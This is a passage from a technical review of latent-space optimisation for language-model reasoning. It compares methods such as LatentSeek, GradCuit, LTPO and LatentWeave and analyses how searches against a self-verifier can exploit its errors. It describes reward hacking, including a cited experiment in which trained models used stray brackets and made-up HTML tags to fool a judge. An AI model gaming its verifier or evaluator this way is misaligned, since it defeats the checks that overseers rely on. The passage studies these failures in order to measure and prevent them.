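Yu and colleagues also sampled five answers per question and chose one either by the model's verdict or by majority vote. Over all 30 settings, with both answer formats, choosing by verdict gave 60.1% and voting gave 62.1%. The sampling settings were the same, so the model's judgement of its answers was a worse guide than agreement among them. GradCuit reached 64.5% using the model's verdict, but it started from a greedy answer and had the added sentence, while the sampled answers had neither.

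### LatentWeave against Best-of-N

Meng and colleagues compared latent optimisation and Best-of-N with the same verifier and the same number of scored answers. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 65.90% with ordinary decoding, 69.47% with the best of 96 samples, and 71.53% when LatentWeave used 96 scored samples to update the hidden states. Adding hints from the separately trained model raised accuracy further, to 72.03%.

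LatentWeave provides the best evidence that latent optimisation can do more than select among samples. After the last update, the model greedily decodes a new answer instead of returning the highest-scoring sample, so a lucky score for one sample can't directly determine the result, as it can in Best-of-N.

However, the advantage is about 21 questions out of 1,000, and two details make it less certain. When measuring token use, Meng and colleagues counted 5,600 tokens per question for Best-of-N, or about 58 for each of the 96 samples, while majority voting used about 350 per sample. Unless the counts leave something out, the Best-of-N samples were too short to contain much reasoning. In separate tests of individual settings, the default values gave only 68.2% to 68.5% on MathVista, below the Best-of-N result. Those tests may have used different questions, but the paper doesn't explain the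 lower scores.

For the same number of scored answers, the full method also used more time and memory per question than Best-of-N, at 52 seconds and 41 GB compared with 31 seconds and 21 GB. Best-of-N could have scored more samples in the extra time, although selecting from more samples with an imperfect verifier might not have helped.

### Losses from late changes

The LatentWeave tests also include a case where latent optimisation clearly reduced accuracy. Meng and colleagues restricted the updates to different parts of the reasoning and measured accuracy on MathVista and on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images.

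| Part of the reasoning optimised | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.90% | 56.89% |
| First 30% | 67.00% | 57.41% |
| Middle | 64.47% | 54.93% |
| Last 30% | 58.80% | 51.22% |
| All | 72.03% | 63.15% |

Optimising only the last part lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on MathVista and 5.7 on MMMU. Meng and colleagues suggest that late updates can leave earlier mistakes in place or disturb the rest of the answer.

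Two different failures would produce these figures. The updates may raise the verifier's score by making a wrong solution look more complete or consistent, which would be reward hacking. Or they may damage the closing lines, perhaps by changing the selected option or breaking the required format, so that the score falls along with accuracy. Meng and colleagues don't report verifier scores for these runs, so their results can't distinguish the two. Their audit of the verifier can't either, because it used a separate set of answers.

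The baseline is also uncertain. The figures in the last row match the full method with hints, so the partial versions may have had hints too. If they did, they should be compared with hints alone, which gave 68.47% on MathVista and 59.22% on MMMU. By that comparison, even optimising the first part lowered accuracy.

Later changes worked better in LatentSeek than in LatentWeave. When Li and colleagues started the changes 40% of the way through the answer, accuracy on GSM8K was 5.2 points above ordinary prompting but 7.6 points below the usual version, which alters the opening. The stopping rule may explain why the later changes still helped. LatentSeek leaves an answer unchanged if it passes at once, whereas LatentWeave completes its updates on every question, even those the model had already answered correctly. The models, tasks and step sizes also differ, so this explanation needs a direct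 test.

### Unintelligible text with right answers

Some of LatentSeek's right answers begin with text that makes little sense. On GSM8K, LLaMA 3.1 8B often opened its optimised solutions with strings such as "thecy" and "theella". In one problem about two trains, the original solution was fluent but gave the wrong answer, 197.5 miles. The optimised one began "Let find this, let'll more understand it" and reached the right answer, 230. In another problem, which asked for a program's total downloads over three months, the original answer was 213. The optimised solution used the phrase "total downloads of downloads" and reached the right answer, 366.

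The search alters only the opening of an answer, and the frozen model writes the rest normally. In the downloads example, the calculation 60 + 180 + 126 = 366 is readable. The damaged opening may only have led the model to a different continuation, as another random sample might have done. Li and colleagues' examples support this explanation better than their more ambitious conclusion that the best reasoning path for a language model may differ from human reasoning.

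Given these cases, strange text alone is weak evidence of an exploited score. A filter that rejected strange text would discard some right answers and miss fluent wrong ones such as LTPO's 120. The examples are also hand-picked. A useful measurement would compare the verifier's pass rate for wrong answers with garbled openings to its pass rate for wrong answers with normal ones.

Yu and colleagues show a case in which LatentSeek's text became garbled and the answer stayed wrong. The task is to find an odd number *t* between 0 and 23 such that *t* + 2 is the inverse of *t* modulo 23, meaning that their product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The right answer is 17. LatentSeek changed the answer from 19 to 20, which is even, and repeated a word. GradCuit started from 20 and reached 17.

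GradCuit updates only after a rejection, so its verifier must have rejected 20. Both methods used the same verifier prompt with greedy decoding, and the verifier saw only the question and the final answer. If the two examples come from the same model, the verifier also rejected LatentSeek's 20, and the search ended because it ran out of updates. LatentSeek's final text alone is not enough to distinguish this from a false accept.

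### Why LatentSeek's gains vary between studies

Two later studies retested LatentSeek, and some of its gains shrank or disappeared. One, by Yu and colleagues, shares four authors with the original study, and the other, *Thinking on the Fly*, comes from a separate group. The results differ most for LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

| Study | Answer format | No search | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | boxed | 50.2% | 78.5% |
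| Li and colleagues | JSON | 69.1% | 83.7% |
| *Thinking on the Fly* | boxed | 76.9% | 53.2% |
| *Thinking on the Fly* | JSON | not reported | 83.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | boxed | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | JSON | 76.6% | 78.2% |

With boxed answers and no search, the same model scored 50%, 77% and 82% on the same benchmark in three studies that used almost the same instruction. This 31-point spread is larger than any gain from the search. Li and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, Yu and colleagues to 2,048 and *Thinking on the Fly* to 4,096, but the papers don't establish what caused the spread. Li and colleagues also worded their instruction for JSON answers differently from Yu and colleagues. LatentSeek added 28 points where the starting accuracy was low and less than one where it was high.

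The result of 53.2% is harder to explain. *Thinking on the Fly* used the official LatentSeek code, and a second table in the paper gives 49.9% for what appears to be the same setting. Both figures are close to the 50.2% that Li and colleagues measured without a search. Their run in this setting had an extra reward for correct formatting, which the later test may have lacked. In the JSON format, which needed no such reward, the later test reproduced the original result. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two studies agree to within about two points on GSM8K and MATH-500 in both formats.

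The comparison by Yu and colleagues is more controlled, because every method used the same prompts, length limits and answer-only verifier. Across five models and both formats, LatentSeek gained only 0.8 points on GSM8K, compared with 12.7 in the original study, which used a partly different set of models. It gained 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 5.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The simpler verifier may also have made LatentSeek weaker than its original version.

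A verifier can easily detect a missing box or an unfinished answer, and correcting either can turn a failure into a success without improving the mathematics. A search can therefore produce large gains even if the verifier is poor at detecting wrong answers. Gains on well-formatted answers are better evidence that the score tracks correctness, and in these tests they were much smaller.

### The missing measurement

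None of the papers on LatentSeek, GradCuit, LTPO and LatentWeave plots the verifier's score together with correctness over many updates on the same questions. Li and colleagues come closest, plotting the average reward during the search on GSM8K in one chart and accuracy against the number of updates in another. Both averages could rise if the verifier became more accurate or if a few questions improved while false accepts accumulated on others, so the charts can't distinguish the two cases.

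A direct test could extend the audit described earlier, which switches off the stopping rule and runs questions with known answers through every update. For each question, researchers would save the text of each solution, the verifier's score, and whether the marking program could read the answer. If the score rose while the answer stayed wrong or became wrong, the search exploited the verifier. If the score and correctness fell together, the updates damaged the answer. A right answer that the marking program couldn't read would count as a formatting failure.

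The test would also need controls. Ordinary samples for the same questions would isolate drift. Random moves of the same length as the real updates would show whether the gradient makes false accepts more common. A second verifier that the search never uses could also score the saved texts. If only the first verifier's scores rose on wrong answers, the search would have found weaknesses specific to that verifier. If both verifiers' scores rose, the answers would have become more convincing in general.

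Such a study would have to be larger than many published ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-accept rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 300 wrong answers from ordinary sampling and as many from altered states. They would need more if several answers came from the same question. An AIME set has only 30 problems, and a strong model makes few mistakes on GSM8K, so researchers would need a larger set of hard questions. The same design would suit related methods, such as the image-generation search MILR, the text-based LatentEvolve and the visual method in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*.

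## Keeping the optimised states close to where they began

A verifier that is reliable on ordinary answers may become less reliable as a search moves the hidden states away from their usual values. One remedy is regularisation, which limits how far the optimisation can go to raise the score. A method can penalise distance from the starting states, change only part of the answer, or favour text to which the unaltered model assigns high probability. These methods do not require a better verifier, and they help to the extent that correct answers lie closer to the starting point than the wrong answers the verifier accepts.

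### LatentWeave's anchoring penalty

LatentWeave typically divides an answer into four segments and optimises their hidden states one segment at a time. If *h* stands for all the adjustable numbers in a segment and *h*₀ for their starting values, Meng and colleagues minimise

*L*(*h*) = −(1/*M*) Σ_m *A_m* Σ_t log π(*y_t* | *h_t*) + (λ/2) ‖*h* − *h*₀‖².

The first part is a score-function objective. The model samples *M* = 4 continuations, and *A_m* is the reward of sample *m* minus the average reward of the other three. The inner sum covers that sample's tokens within the segment. The second part is the anchoring penalty, which is proportional to the square of the straight-line distance from the starting point.

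The penalty acts like a spring, with a pull proportional to the distance. If *g* is the reward gradient, meaning the direction in which the first part alone would move the states, one update is

*h* ← *h* + η [ *g* − λ(*h* − *h*₀) ].

If *g* stayed constant, the states would settle where the two terms in the brackets cancel, at a distance of ‖*g*‖/λ from where they began. Doubling the penalty weight λ would halve that distance.

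The published settings are a penalty weight of 0.05, a step size of 0.01, six updates per segment and a cap of 1 on the length of the gradient. With a reward gradient of length 1, the balance point is 1/0.05 = 20 away from the start. Under a constant gradient, the distance after *k* updates is

(‖*g*‖/λ) [ 1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k* ],

which gives 0.0599 for six updates. Without any penalty it would be 0.06, so the penalty shortens the move by about 0.1%. A smaller gradient doesn't change this proportion. Six updates cover 0.3% of the way to the balance point whatever the gradient's length, and getting halfway would take nearly 1,400.

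At a distance of 0.06, the penalty's pull is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, compared with up to 1 for the reward gradient. Nearly all the restraint therefore comes from the cap and the number of updates, which allow six steps of at most 0.01 each. Halving the movement within six updates would require a penalty weight of about 29, nearly 600 times the published value. When all four samples earn the same reward, the reward gradient is zero and the penalty acts alone, but each update still moves the states only 0.05% of the way back to where they began.

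These figures depend on the optimiser. Meng and colleagues write the update as plain gradient descent, and mention AdamW, a variant of Adam, only for training the separate model that supplies hints. With Adam, the cap would have little effect, because Adam largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. Each coordinate would move by about 0.01 per update. Six updates could move a segment of 50 tokens, with 3,584 coordinates each, a distance of about 25. The penalty's pull there would be about 1.3, enough to matter a great deal. Under plain gradient descent, the same segment moves by an average of only 0.00014 per coordinate.

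They also depend on where the penalty measures from. The updates to the first segment start at the reference states. But if those updates change the text, the model computes new states for the later segments, and the paper doesn't specify whether the references change too. If the references stayed the same, the penalty would pull the new answer towards states computed for the old one. That pull could be much larger than 0.003, although the cap would still limit each update to 0.01.

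Meng and colleagues don't report an experiment that measures how much the penalty contributes. They vary the segment length, the number of hints, the number of updates and the weights of the verifier's checks, but not the penalty weight, the step size or the cap. LatentWeave's results therefore provide no evidence that an anchoring penalty prevents reward hacking.

The small distances also make the method's gains harder to explain. Suppose the difference between two tokens' output-layer vectors has length 2. A move of 0.06 can then change the gap between their raw scores by at most 0.12, even if the whole move is made at a single position. Greedy decoding would switch tokens only if the leading one was at most 13% more probable than the other. Yet latent optimisation without hints raised accuracy on MathVista by 5.6 points. Near ties may be common enough to account for this, since one changed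 token can change all the text after it. Otherwise, the program may have moved the states further than the published formula and settings imply.

### Distance and its effect on the text

GradCuit has neither a penalty nor a cap, yet Yu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy. The table compares how far several searches move the states. The distances are estimates for models with about 4,000 numbers per state, assuming 12 adjustable states in GradCuit and 40 in LatentSeek. The last column shows the change in average accuracy, compared with unchanged states for GradCuit and with ordinary answering for the others.

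| Search | Distance moved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GradCuit with random directions, ten updates | at most 0.01 | +2.2 points |
| LatentWeave without hints, one segment | at most 0.06 | +5.6 points |
| GradCuit, ten updates | about 2 | +4.6 points |
| LatentSeek, one update | about 12 | +12.7 points |
| Random noise added once, variance 1 | about 400 | −0.9 points |

The rows show that distance alone predicts very little, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the models, benchmarks and verifiers differ. The first four searches also include repeated attempts and a verifier, unlike the last.

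Li and colleagues ran the noise control at three levels, and at each one average accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary prompting. Noise with a variance of 1 moves a state of 4,096 numbers by about 64, while LatentSeek's first update moves it by about 1.9. But random changes mostly cancel out when the output layer combines them into a raw score, whereas the changes in a gradient update add up. If the output-layer vectors have roughly normally distributed coordinates, that first update changes the gap between the two leading tokens about 1.5 times as much as the noise typically does. Yet a penalty on squared straight-line distance would be over a thousand times larger for the noise.

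A strict limit on how far the states move doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. GradCuit's random version takes ten steps of length 0.001, so it can't move the states by more than 0.01 in total, but it beat unchanged states in 14 of 15 settings. The effective steps may be even smaller, because Yu and colleagues store the states in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Around a value of 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, while one random step changes a typical coordinate by about 0.000005, so rounding would remove most of these changes. The few that remain can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, after which greedy decoding writes a different solution.

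Yu and colleagues also ran LLaMA 3.2 3B on MATH-500 at seven learning rates, from 0.4 to 1.6 times the usual value. GradCuit's accuracy ranged from 51.4% to 53.8%, a difference of 12 questions out of 500, while LatentSeek's ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%. A fourfold change in step length made little difference to GradCuit, which suggests that it doesn't need a carefully chosen limit within this range. They reported only accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether longer steps produced more false accepts.

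### Changing only part of the answer

LatentSeek lets the search change only a fraction of the hidden states, to keep the reward reliable. Li and colleagues describe the size of this fraction as a compromise, because the search must also be able to change enough states to reach other solutions.

Optimising only a fraction of the hidden states doesn't limit how far each one moves. Halving the fraction leaves the movement per state about the same and reduces the total distance by only about 30%. It also halves the stretch of text that the search can garble directly, but a wrong number or misread condition there can still cause errors in the rest of the solution, even if the rest is fluent.

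LatentWeave eventually optimises the whole answer, but it keeps each finished segment fixed while working on the next. Meng and colleagues tested segments covering 5% to 30% of the answer. Accuracy on MathVista was lowest with the shortest segments (66.5%) and highest with 25% segments (68.5%), then fell to 67.5% at 30%. Results on RealWorldQA followed the same pattern, with a range of 1.2 points.

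Shorter segments let each state move further, because the cap applies to the segment as a whole. With a fifth as many tokens, each state can move about 2.2 times as far on average. The search also makes more updates, about 120 over 20 segments compared with 24 over four. The lower accuracy with 5% segments is consistent with harm from additional movement, but the difference is only two points, and the test changes both the distance per state and the number of updates. The position of the changes also matters, since optimising only the last part of the reasoning clearly lowered accuracy.

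### Keeping the text probable

Another way to measure closeness is to compare the model's outputs instead of its hidden states. An early example is PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models, 2020), which Yu and colleagues describe as updating a frozen model's internal activations with gradients from a separate attribute model, such as a classifier for topic or sentiment. As safeguards, PPLM penalised the divergence between the altered and original next-token probabilities, and drew each token from a weighted geometric mean of the two. The penalty stays small when a change to the hidden states barely affects these probabilities, however large the change is.

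Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, apply a likelihood safeguard to mathematical reasoning. Their method starts with a complete answer and adjusts its logits, the raw scores for every vocabulary token at each position. It lowers

*L*(*y*) = −β *r*(*y*, *c*) − log π(*y* | *c*),

where *r* is the score from a separate reward model, β is its weight, and the last term is the log-probability of the whole text under the frozen language model. They add this term explicitly to prevent reward hacking, because the reward model may be badly calibrated on text that the language model would rarely write.

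Unlike LatentSeek and GradCuit, this method follows the gradient of the reward itself. The reward model receives the highest-scoring token at each position, but the backward pass treats that choice as a smooth set of probabilities. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, gives an approximate gradient for every logit and requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

After several gradient steps, the method samples a new first token from the adjusted logits. If this token differs from the original, the language model writes a new continuation from it. The method keeps the new token only if the reward model scores the resulting answer higher. It then moves on to the next token. To save time, it skips positions where the model is confident or the gradient is small, and it stops revising after a fixed number of continuations, eight in the main tests.

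The method rejected 29% to 40% of its proposed revisions, depending on the model. Ordinary sampling would lead to more rejections. In a series of eight independent samples, the *k*th has a chance of 1/*k* of being the best so far, so the average rejection rate is

1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)/8 = 66%.

Wang and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate without the gradient steps, so the gradients do help raise the reward. But the method uses the same reward model to guide each revision and to decide whether to accept it, so it would also accept a revision that exploits the reward model's errors.

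On MATH-500, the full method reached 80.4% with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B model, compared with 77.8% for Best-of-N with eight samples. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, the figures were 55.8% and 52.2%. So following a reward gradient doesn't have to lower accuracy, at least with this reward model and these safeguards. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the likelihood term from that of the gradients or the rejection step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model and the reward model still seem to limit performance.

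The objective shows what the likelihood term can and can't prevent. It favours a new text *y*′ over the original *y* only if

β [ *r*(*y*′, *c*) − *r*(*y*, *c*) ] > log π(*y* | *c*) − log π(*y*′ | *c*).

Suppose the merchant's wrong solution, ending in $96, is twice as probable as a right one ending in $125. The objective is then higher for the right solution only if its weighted reward is larger by more than 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the wrong solution is 99 times as probable, the margin must exceed 4.6. If a new wrong solution ending in $221 is as probable as the right one and the reward model scores both equally, the objective is the same for both.

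The term can stop a search from producing garbled text, which is improbable, but it penalises fluent mistakes little or not at all. It also tends to favour short solutions, because the log-probability is a sum over tokens. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each lower the sum by about 4.5, nearly as much as the disadvantage of 99 to 1. Adding an arithmetic check could therefore lower a solution's score under the objective, even if the check corrected the answer.

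### Evidence from image generation

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, tested a stricter form of regularisation on image generators that turn a vector of random noise into a picture in a single step. The optimisation keeps the generator's weights fixed and changes the noise to raise a reward model's score. As the vector loses the statistical properties of noise, the pictures develop artefacts.

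Hwang and Sung object that a penalty discourages such drift but doesn't rule it out, and that its weight needs tuning. Their method instead adjusts each reward gradient before using it. It converts the gradient into frequency components, divides them into blocks of 16, and finds the nearest vector in which every block has the overall magnitudes expected of random noise. This prevents a few frequencies from dominating an update. In their experiments, they also adjust the noise vector in the same way after each step.

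With the image generator FLUX, 200 optimisation steps raised a predicted aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.91. Three penalty methods reached 7.02 to 7.13 in the same number of steps. PickScore, a separate model of human preferences that the optimisation didn't use, stayed at about 0.22 throughout. Hwang and Sung tried other penalty weights, but none closed the gap.

This is good evidence that a well-chosen restriction can allow more optimisation than a penalty without visible damage. It is weaker evidence of real improvement, because the held-out score hardly changed while the target score rose by nearly half. The two scores measure different qualities, so the gap between them neither proves nor rules out reward hacking.

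The method also relies on knowing exactly what a normal input looks like. This is possible for an image generator because its designers choose the distribution of its starting noise. A language model's hidden states have no such simple description, and they change with the question and the text so far. Researchers could estimate the states' usual range from many ordinary answers and restrict updates to it. But a state within that range can still lead to a wrong answer, since ordinary sampling produces wrong answers too.

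### Evidence from training

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, question whether staying close to the start is the right aim. When training changes a model's weights, the usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of the starting model. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the weights makes the score fall quickly. Their alternative is to maximise

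*J* − γ ‖∇*J*‖²,

where *J* is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The second term penalises steep slopes instead of distance, so training can move far from the starting model as long as it reaches a flat region. To estimate the required correction, the program computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once a short distance along the gradient.

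Two Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K. In one version, a program compared the final answer with the known one. In the other, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored each answer from 1 to 5 as the judge.

| Test accuracy in % | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B model, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
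| 0.5B model, program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B model, program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without regularisation, optimising against the judge reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it happened even though the judge had the true answer in its prompt. In the smaller model's runs, Ackermann and colleagues observed excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags that misled the judge. Both kinds of regularisation prevented the collapse in accuracy, but penalising steep slopes worked better than penalising distance.

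Another of their experiments suggests that an anchor works better if it is updated during training. They periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current model, so that training could continue from there. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries then beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under a fixed anchor. Weakening the penalty while keeping the anchor fixed didn't match this. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, though, resetting made no real difference, with win rates of 82.0% and 82.5%.

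These results only partly transfer to latent optimisation, because training makes far more updates and can reinforce an exploit. Gradient regularisation also can't be copied directly into GradCuit. Every GradCuit update has a reward of −1, so the length of its gradient reflects how sensitive the rejected text's probability is to the hidden states, not how sharply the verifier's score changes.

Flatness isn't a sign of correctness either. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat but incorrect peaks, although they didn't observe this. GradCuit's verifier would create such peaks. If it wrongly accepts $96, every solution ending in $96 earns the full reward however it is worded, so the reward is flat over a broad region.

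### When the first answer is confidently wrong

Limiting how far the hidden states move cannot help if the verifier accepts a wrong first answer, because LatentSeek and GradCuit then stop before changing them. The false accept comes from the verifier and the original model, which an anchoring penalty does not affect.

If the verifier does reject the first answer, a limit can block the correction. To change which token greedy decoding picks, the search has to close the gap between the two tokens' raw scores. The shortest move that closes it has length equal to the gap divided by the length of the difference between the tokens' output-layer vectors. Suppose again that the difference has length 2. If "gadgets" has a probability of 0.6 and "jewellery" 0.3, the gap is 0.69 and the shortest move is 0.35. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the gap is 4.6 and the shortest move is 2.3. A limit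 of 1 would allow the first correction but prevent the second, even though the answer is equally wrong in both cases.

A tight limit on how far the hidden states can move lets the search change only the model's hesitant choices. The model's confident answers may be right more often than its hesitant ones, and if so, the search will spoil fewer right answers. This is the best argument for a tight limit. But the limit helps least on questions where the model has a firm misconception, and there the verifier may have the same misconception because it has the same weights.

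To find out whether a useful distance limit exists, researchers could take questions with known answers and record how far the states have moved when a search first reaches a right answer and when it first reaches a wrong one that the verifier accepts. If the wrong answers usually lie further away, a limit between the two distances would prevent more errors than corrections. If the distances overlap, a tighter limit mainly reduces errors and corrections alike.

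Ackermann and colleagues' training results show that this kind of restraint can reduce the damage from a bad reward but also block much of the improvement available from a good one. With the unreliable judge, the KL penalty raised the smaller model's final accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2%. With the program that checked answers exactly, it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

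## Limiting the number of steps and deciding when to stop

In neural network training, early stopping usually means ending training when the error on held-out examples stops falling. In latent optimisation, the term can refer to three different rules. A step budget caps the number of updates for each question. Stopping on acceptance ends the search as soon as the verifier passes an answer or the score clears a threshold. For a calibrated limit, developers choose the number of updates that produced the most correct answers on questions with known answers.

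Suppose that a search on the merchant's question, if left to run, would produce the answers $96, $221, $125 and $96, in that order, and that the verifier wrongly accepts $221. A budget of two updates that ignores the verdicts returns $125, and a budget of three returns $96. Stopping when the verifier accepts an answer returns $221. Neither rule uses any information about which answer is right. Only a calibrated limit is based on correctness, because its developers set it by counting right answers to similar questions. That count measures correctness only on average, so the limit can't identify the right answer to this question either.

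The published methods combine these rules in different ways.

| Method | Step budget | What ends the search early | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSeek | 10 | a score above the threshold | the latest answer |
| GradCuit | 10 | a verdict of True | the latest answer |
| LTPO | 20 in 17 of 20 published settings, otherwise 5 or 10 | nothing | an answer written from the most confident state |
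| LatentWeave | 6 per segment, usually 24 in all | nothing | a new answer from the final states |

### What stopping on acceptance saves

GradCuit writes an average of 2.42 solutions per question. Without its stopping rule it would write eleven, so the rule cuts the number by more than three-quarters. Stopping at the first solution the verifier accepts also keeps later steps from replacing a correct answer, but it means that a wrong answer becomes final if the verifier accepts it.

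LatentSeek averages about one update per question on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH-500. Li and colleagues describe this as rapid convergence, but a short search shows only that the verifier soon accepted an answer. In the GradCuit tests on GPQA-Diamond with boxed answers, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.79 updates per question and got 38.4% right, while Qwen3 4B averaged 3.98 and got 52.5% right. Qwen3 4B may have searched longer partly because it was more willing to reject its own answers. A low average number of updates is therefore no evidence that a method works well, and on hard questions it should arouse suspicion.

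Even short searches can be slow. *Thinking on the Fly* timed LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K and found that LatentSeek took 49 to 62 seconds per question, depending on the answer format, while ordinary step-by-step answering took about 6. On AIME 2024, LatentSeek took 872 to 1,002 seconds and step-by-step answering took 63. Most of the extra time probably goes on verification. In the JSON format, Li and colleagues counted 0.58 updates per question for this model on GSM8K, which makes 1.58 solutions including the first. At 6 seconds each, writing those would take about 9 of the 62 seconds. A faster verifier might therefore save more time than a smaller step budget.

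The computing time used for extra steps could also go to other things, such as longer answers. When *Thinking on the Fly* raised the maximum answer length from 4,096 to 64,000 tokens, Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the two AIME sets rose from 10% to 75% without any search. Adding LTPO raised it to 80%, or three more problems out of 60.

### What more steps do

Li and colleagues plotted LatentSeek's accuracy on GSM8K against the number of updates. Accuracy kept rising with the oracle reward, but with the self-reward it rose quickly, flattened, and began to rise again after many more updates. They attribute the flat stretch to the self-reward's limited accuracy.

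The stopping rule explains much of the shape of these curves. LatentSeek decodes greedily, so a higher step limit extends the searches that haven't stopped without changing their earlier steps. Under the oracle reward, a search continues only while its answer is wrong, so further updates can't lower accuracy, whatever they do to the hidden states. Under the self-reward, a search may continue because the verifier rejected a right answer, and another update may lose that answer. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the search stops and the answer stays wrong however high the limit is.

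Raising the limit on updates also affects only the questions whose search is still running at the old limit. Qwen2.5 14B averaged 0.14 updates in the JSON format, so at most 1.4% of its searches can have reached the tenth update, and allowing it a hundred updates could change its accuracy by no more than 1.4 points. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 4.59 updates, so up to 46% of its searches may still have been running at that point. Accuracy can therefore level off as the limit rises either because further updates have stopped helping or because few searches are still running.

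Best-of-N is another way to measure how much extra attempts help under a self-reward. Li and colleagues ran it with three and ten samples, using the JSON format and the same five models.

| Average accuracy in % | Best of 3 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.95 | 66.73 |
| MATH-500 | 47.08 | 47.28 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.33 | 4.66 |

Seven extra samples raised the score by nearly five points on the easy benchmark and gave one more correct answer in 500 on the harder one. On AIME, the five models together solved seven of 150 problems with the extra samples and eight without them. The differences on the two harder sets are too small to show either benefit or harm.

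The largest published limit is the 256 updates allowed in the oracle test described earlier. With that limit, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 16 points higher on MATH-500 than its average with a limit of ten. It used an average of 61.8 updates per question. The 17.2% of questions it never solved must have used all 256, which accounts for 44 of the 61.8 average, so the solved questions averaged about 21 updates. By the same calculation, the seven AIME problems it solved averaged about 67 updates.

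Those late successes depend on a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. To solve a problem on the 67th update, the search has to reject 67 wrong answers in a row. A verifier that independently passed 5% of wrong answers would reject all 67 only 3% of the time, and one that passed 1% would do so about half the time. None of the self-verifiers discussed so far comes close to a 1% false-accept rate on hard questions. The result shows that a long search can reach right answers, but a frozen model that judges itself would usually have stopped before reaching them.

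LatentWeave uses its full budget of updates on every question. Meng and colleagues varied the number of updates per segment from three to seven, and accuracy peaked at six, the default. The best and worst settings differed by at most two points, which is 20 questions on MathVista and about 15 on RealWorldQA. The peak is weak evidence that a seventh update does harm. If 100 of the 1,000 MathVista questions are answered correctly under only one of two settings, the difference in accuracy between those settings has a standard error of one point. Going from three updates to seven also raises the number of scored samples per question from 48 to 112, so the sweep can't separate the effect of moving the hidden states further from the effect of using more feedback.

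The effect of a step limit depends on the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 allow the same total movement as one step of 0.1, although the ten steps can change direction. This matters most when a method follows the gradient of the score. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a value function, a network that predicts the eventual reward from a hidden state, and then moved a frozen model's hidden states along the value function's gradient while the model was answering. In such methods, the size and number of steps jointly determine how strongly the search exploits the value function's errors, so developers have to tune them together.

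### Keeping the most confident state

LTPO runs all its rounds, then writes its answer from the vectors of the round with the highest confidence, which may not be the last. In the comparison from *Thinking on the Fly* mentioned earlier, this gave more correct answers than using the last round's vectors.

That comparison covered one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on one fairly easy benchmark, ASDiv-Aug. The full method was only 0.19 points more accurate there than unoptimised placeholders, so the comparison doesn't show that the search helped. Selecting by confidence may mainly have avoided damage from the noise that LTPO adds to its vectors.

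The paper also reports diminishing returns from extra rounds, and suggests that confidence may be tracking correctness less closely. Selecting the highest score would produce diminishing returns by itself. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean after 5 rounds, 1.54 after 10, 1.87 after 20 and 2.16 after 40. Going from 20 rounds to 40 would therefore raise the highest score by an average of only 0.29 standard deviations, even if confidence tracked correctness perfectly.

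A rule that keeps the highest score also tends to keep the largest errors in the score. Suppose confidence is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one that tracks correctness and an unrelated one with three times the variance. On average, the most confident of 20 states is then still better than a typical one, but only by a quarter of its lead in confidence. The rest of the lead comes from the unrelated part. Measuring confidence again wouldn't help, because the frozen model computes the same value from the same vectors.

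In this example, selection exaggerates the improvement but never reverses it. More selection lowers accuracy only if wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores than among the merely high ones.

### When the true reward rises and then falls

Khalaf and colleagues analyse this pattern for methods that select among ordinary samples. "Hacking threshold" is their term for the point where reward hacking starts, by their definition given earlier.

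For Best-of-N the mathematics is short. Rank all the answers that the model might write by their proxy score, and let *u* be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of *n* independent samples ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*^*n*. Its rank therefore has density *n u*^(*n* − 1). If *r*(*u*) is the average true reward of answers at rank *u*, the expected true reward of the winner is

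*f*(*n*) = ∫ *r*(*u*) *n u*^(*n* − 1) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to 1.

Raising *n* shifts weight towards the highest ranks, so the outcome depends more and more on what the top of the ranking contains.

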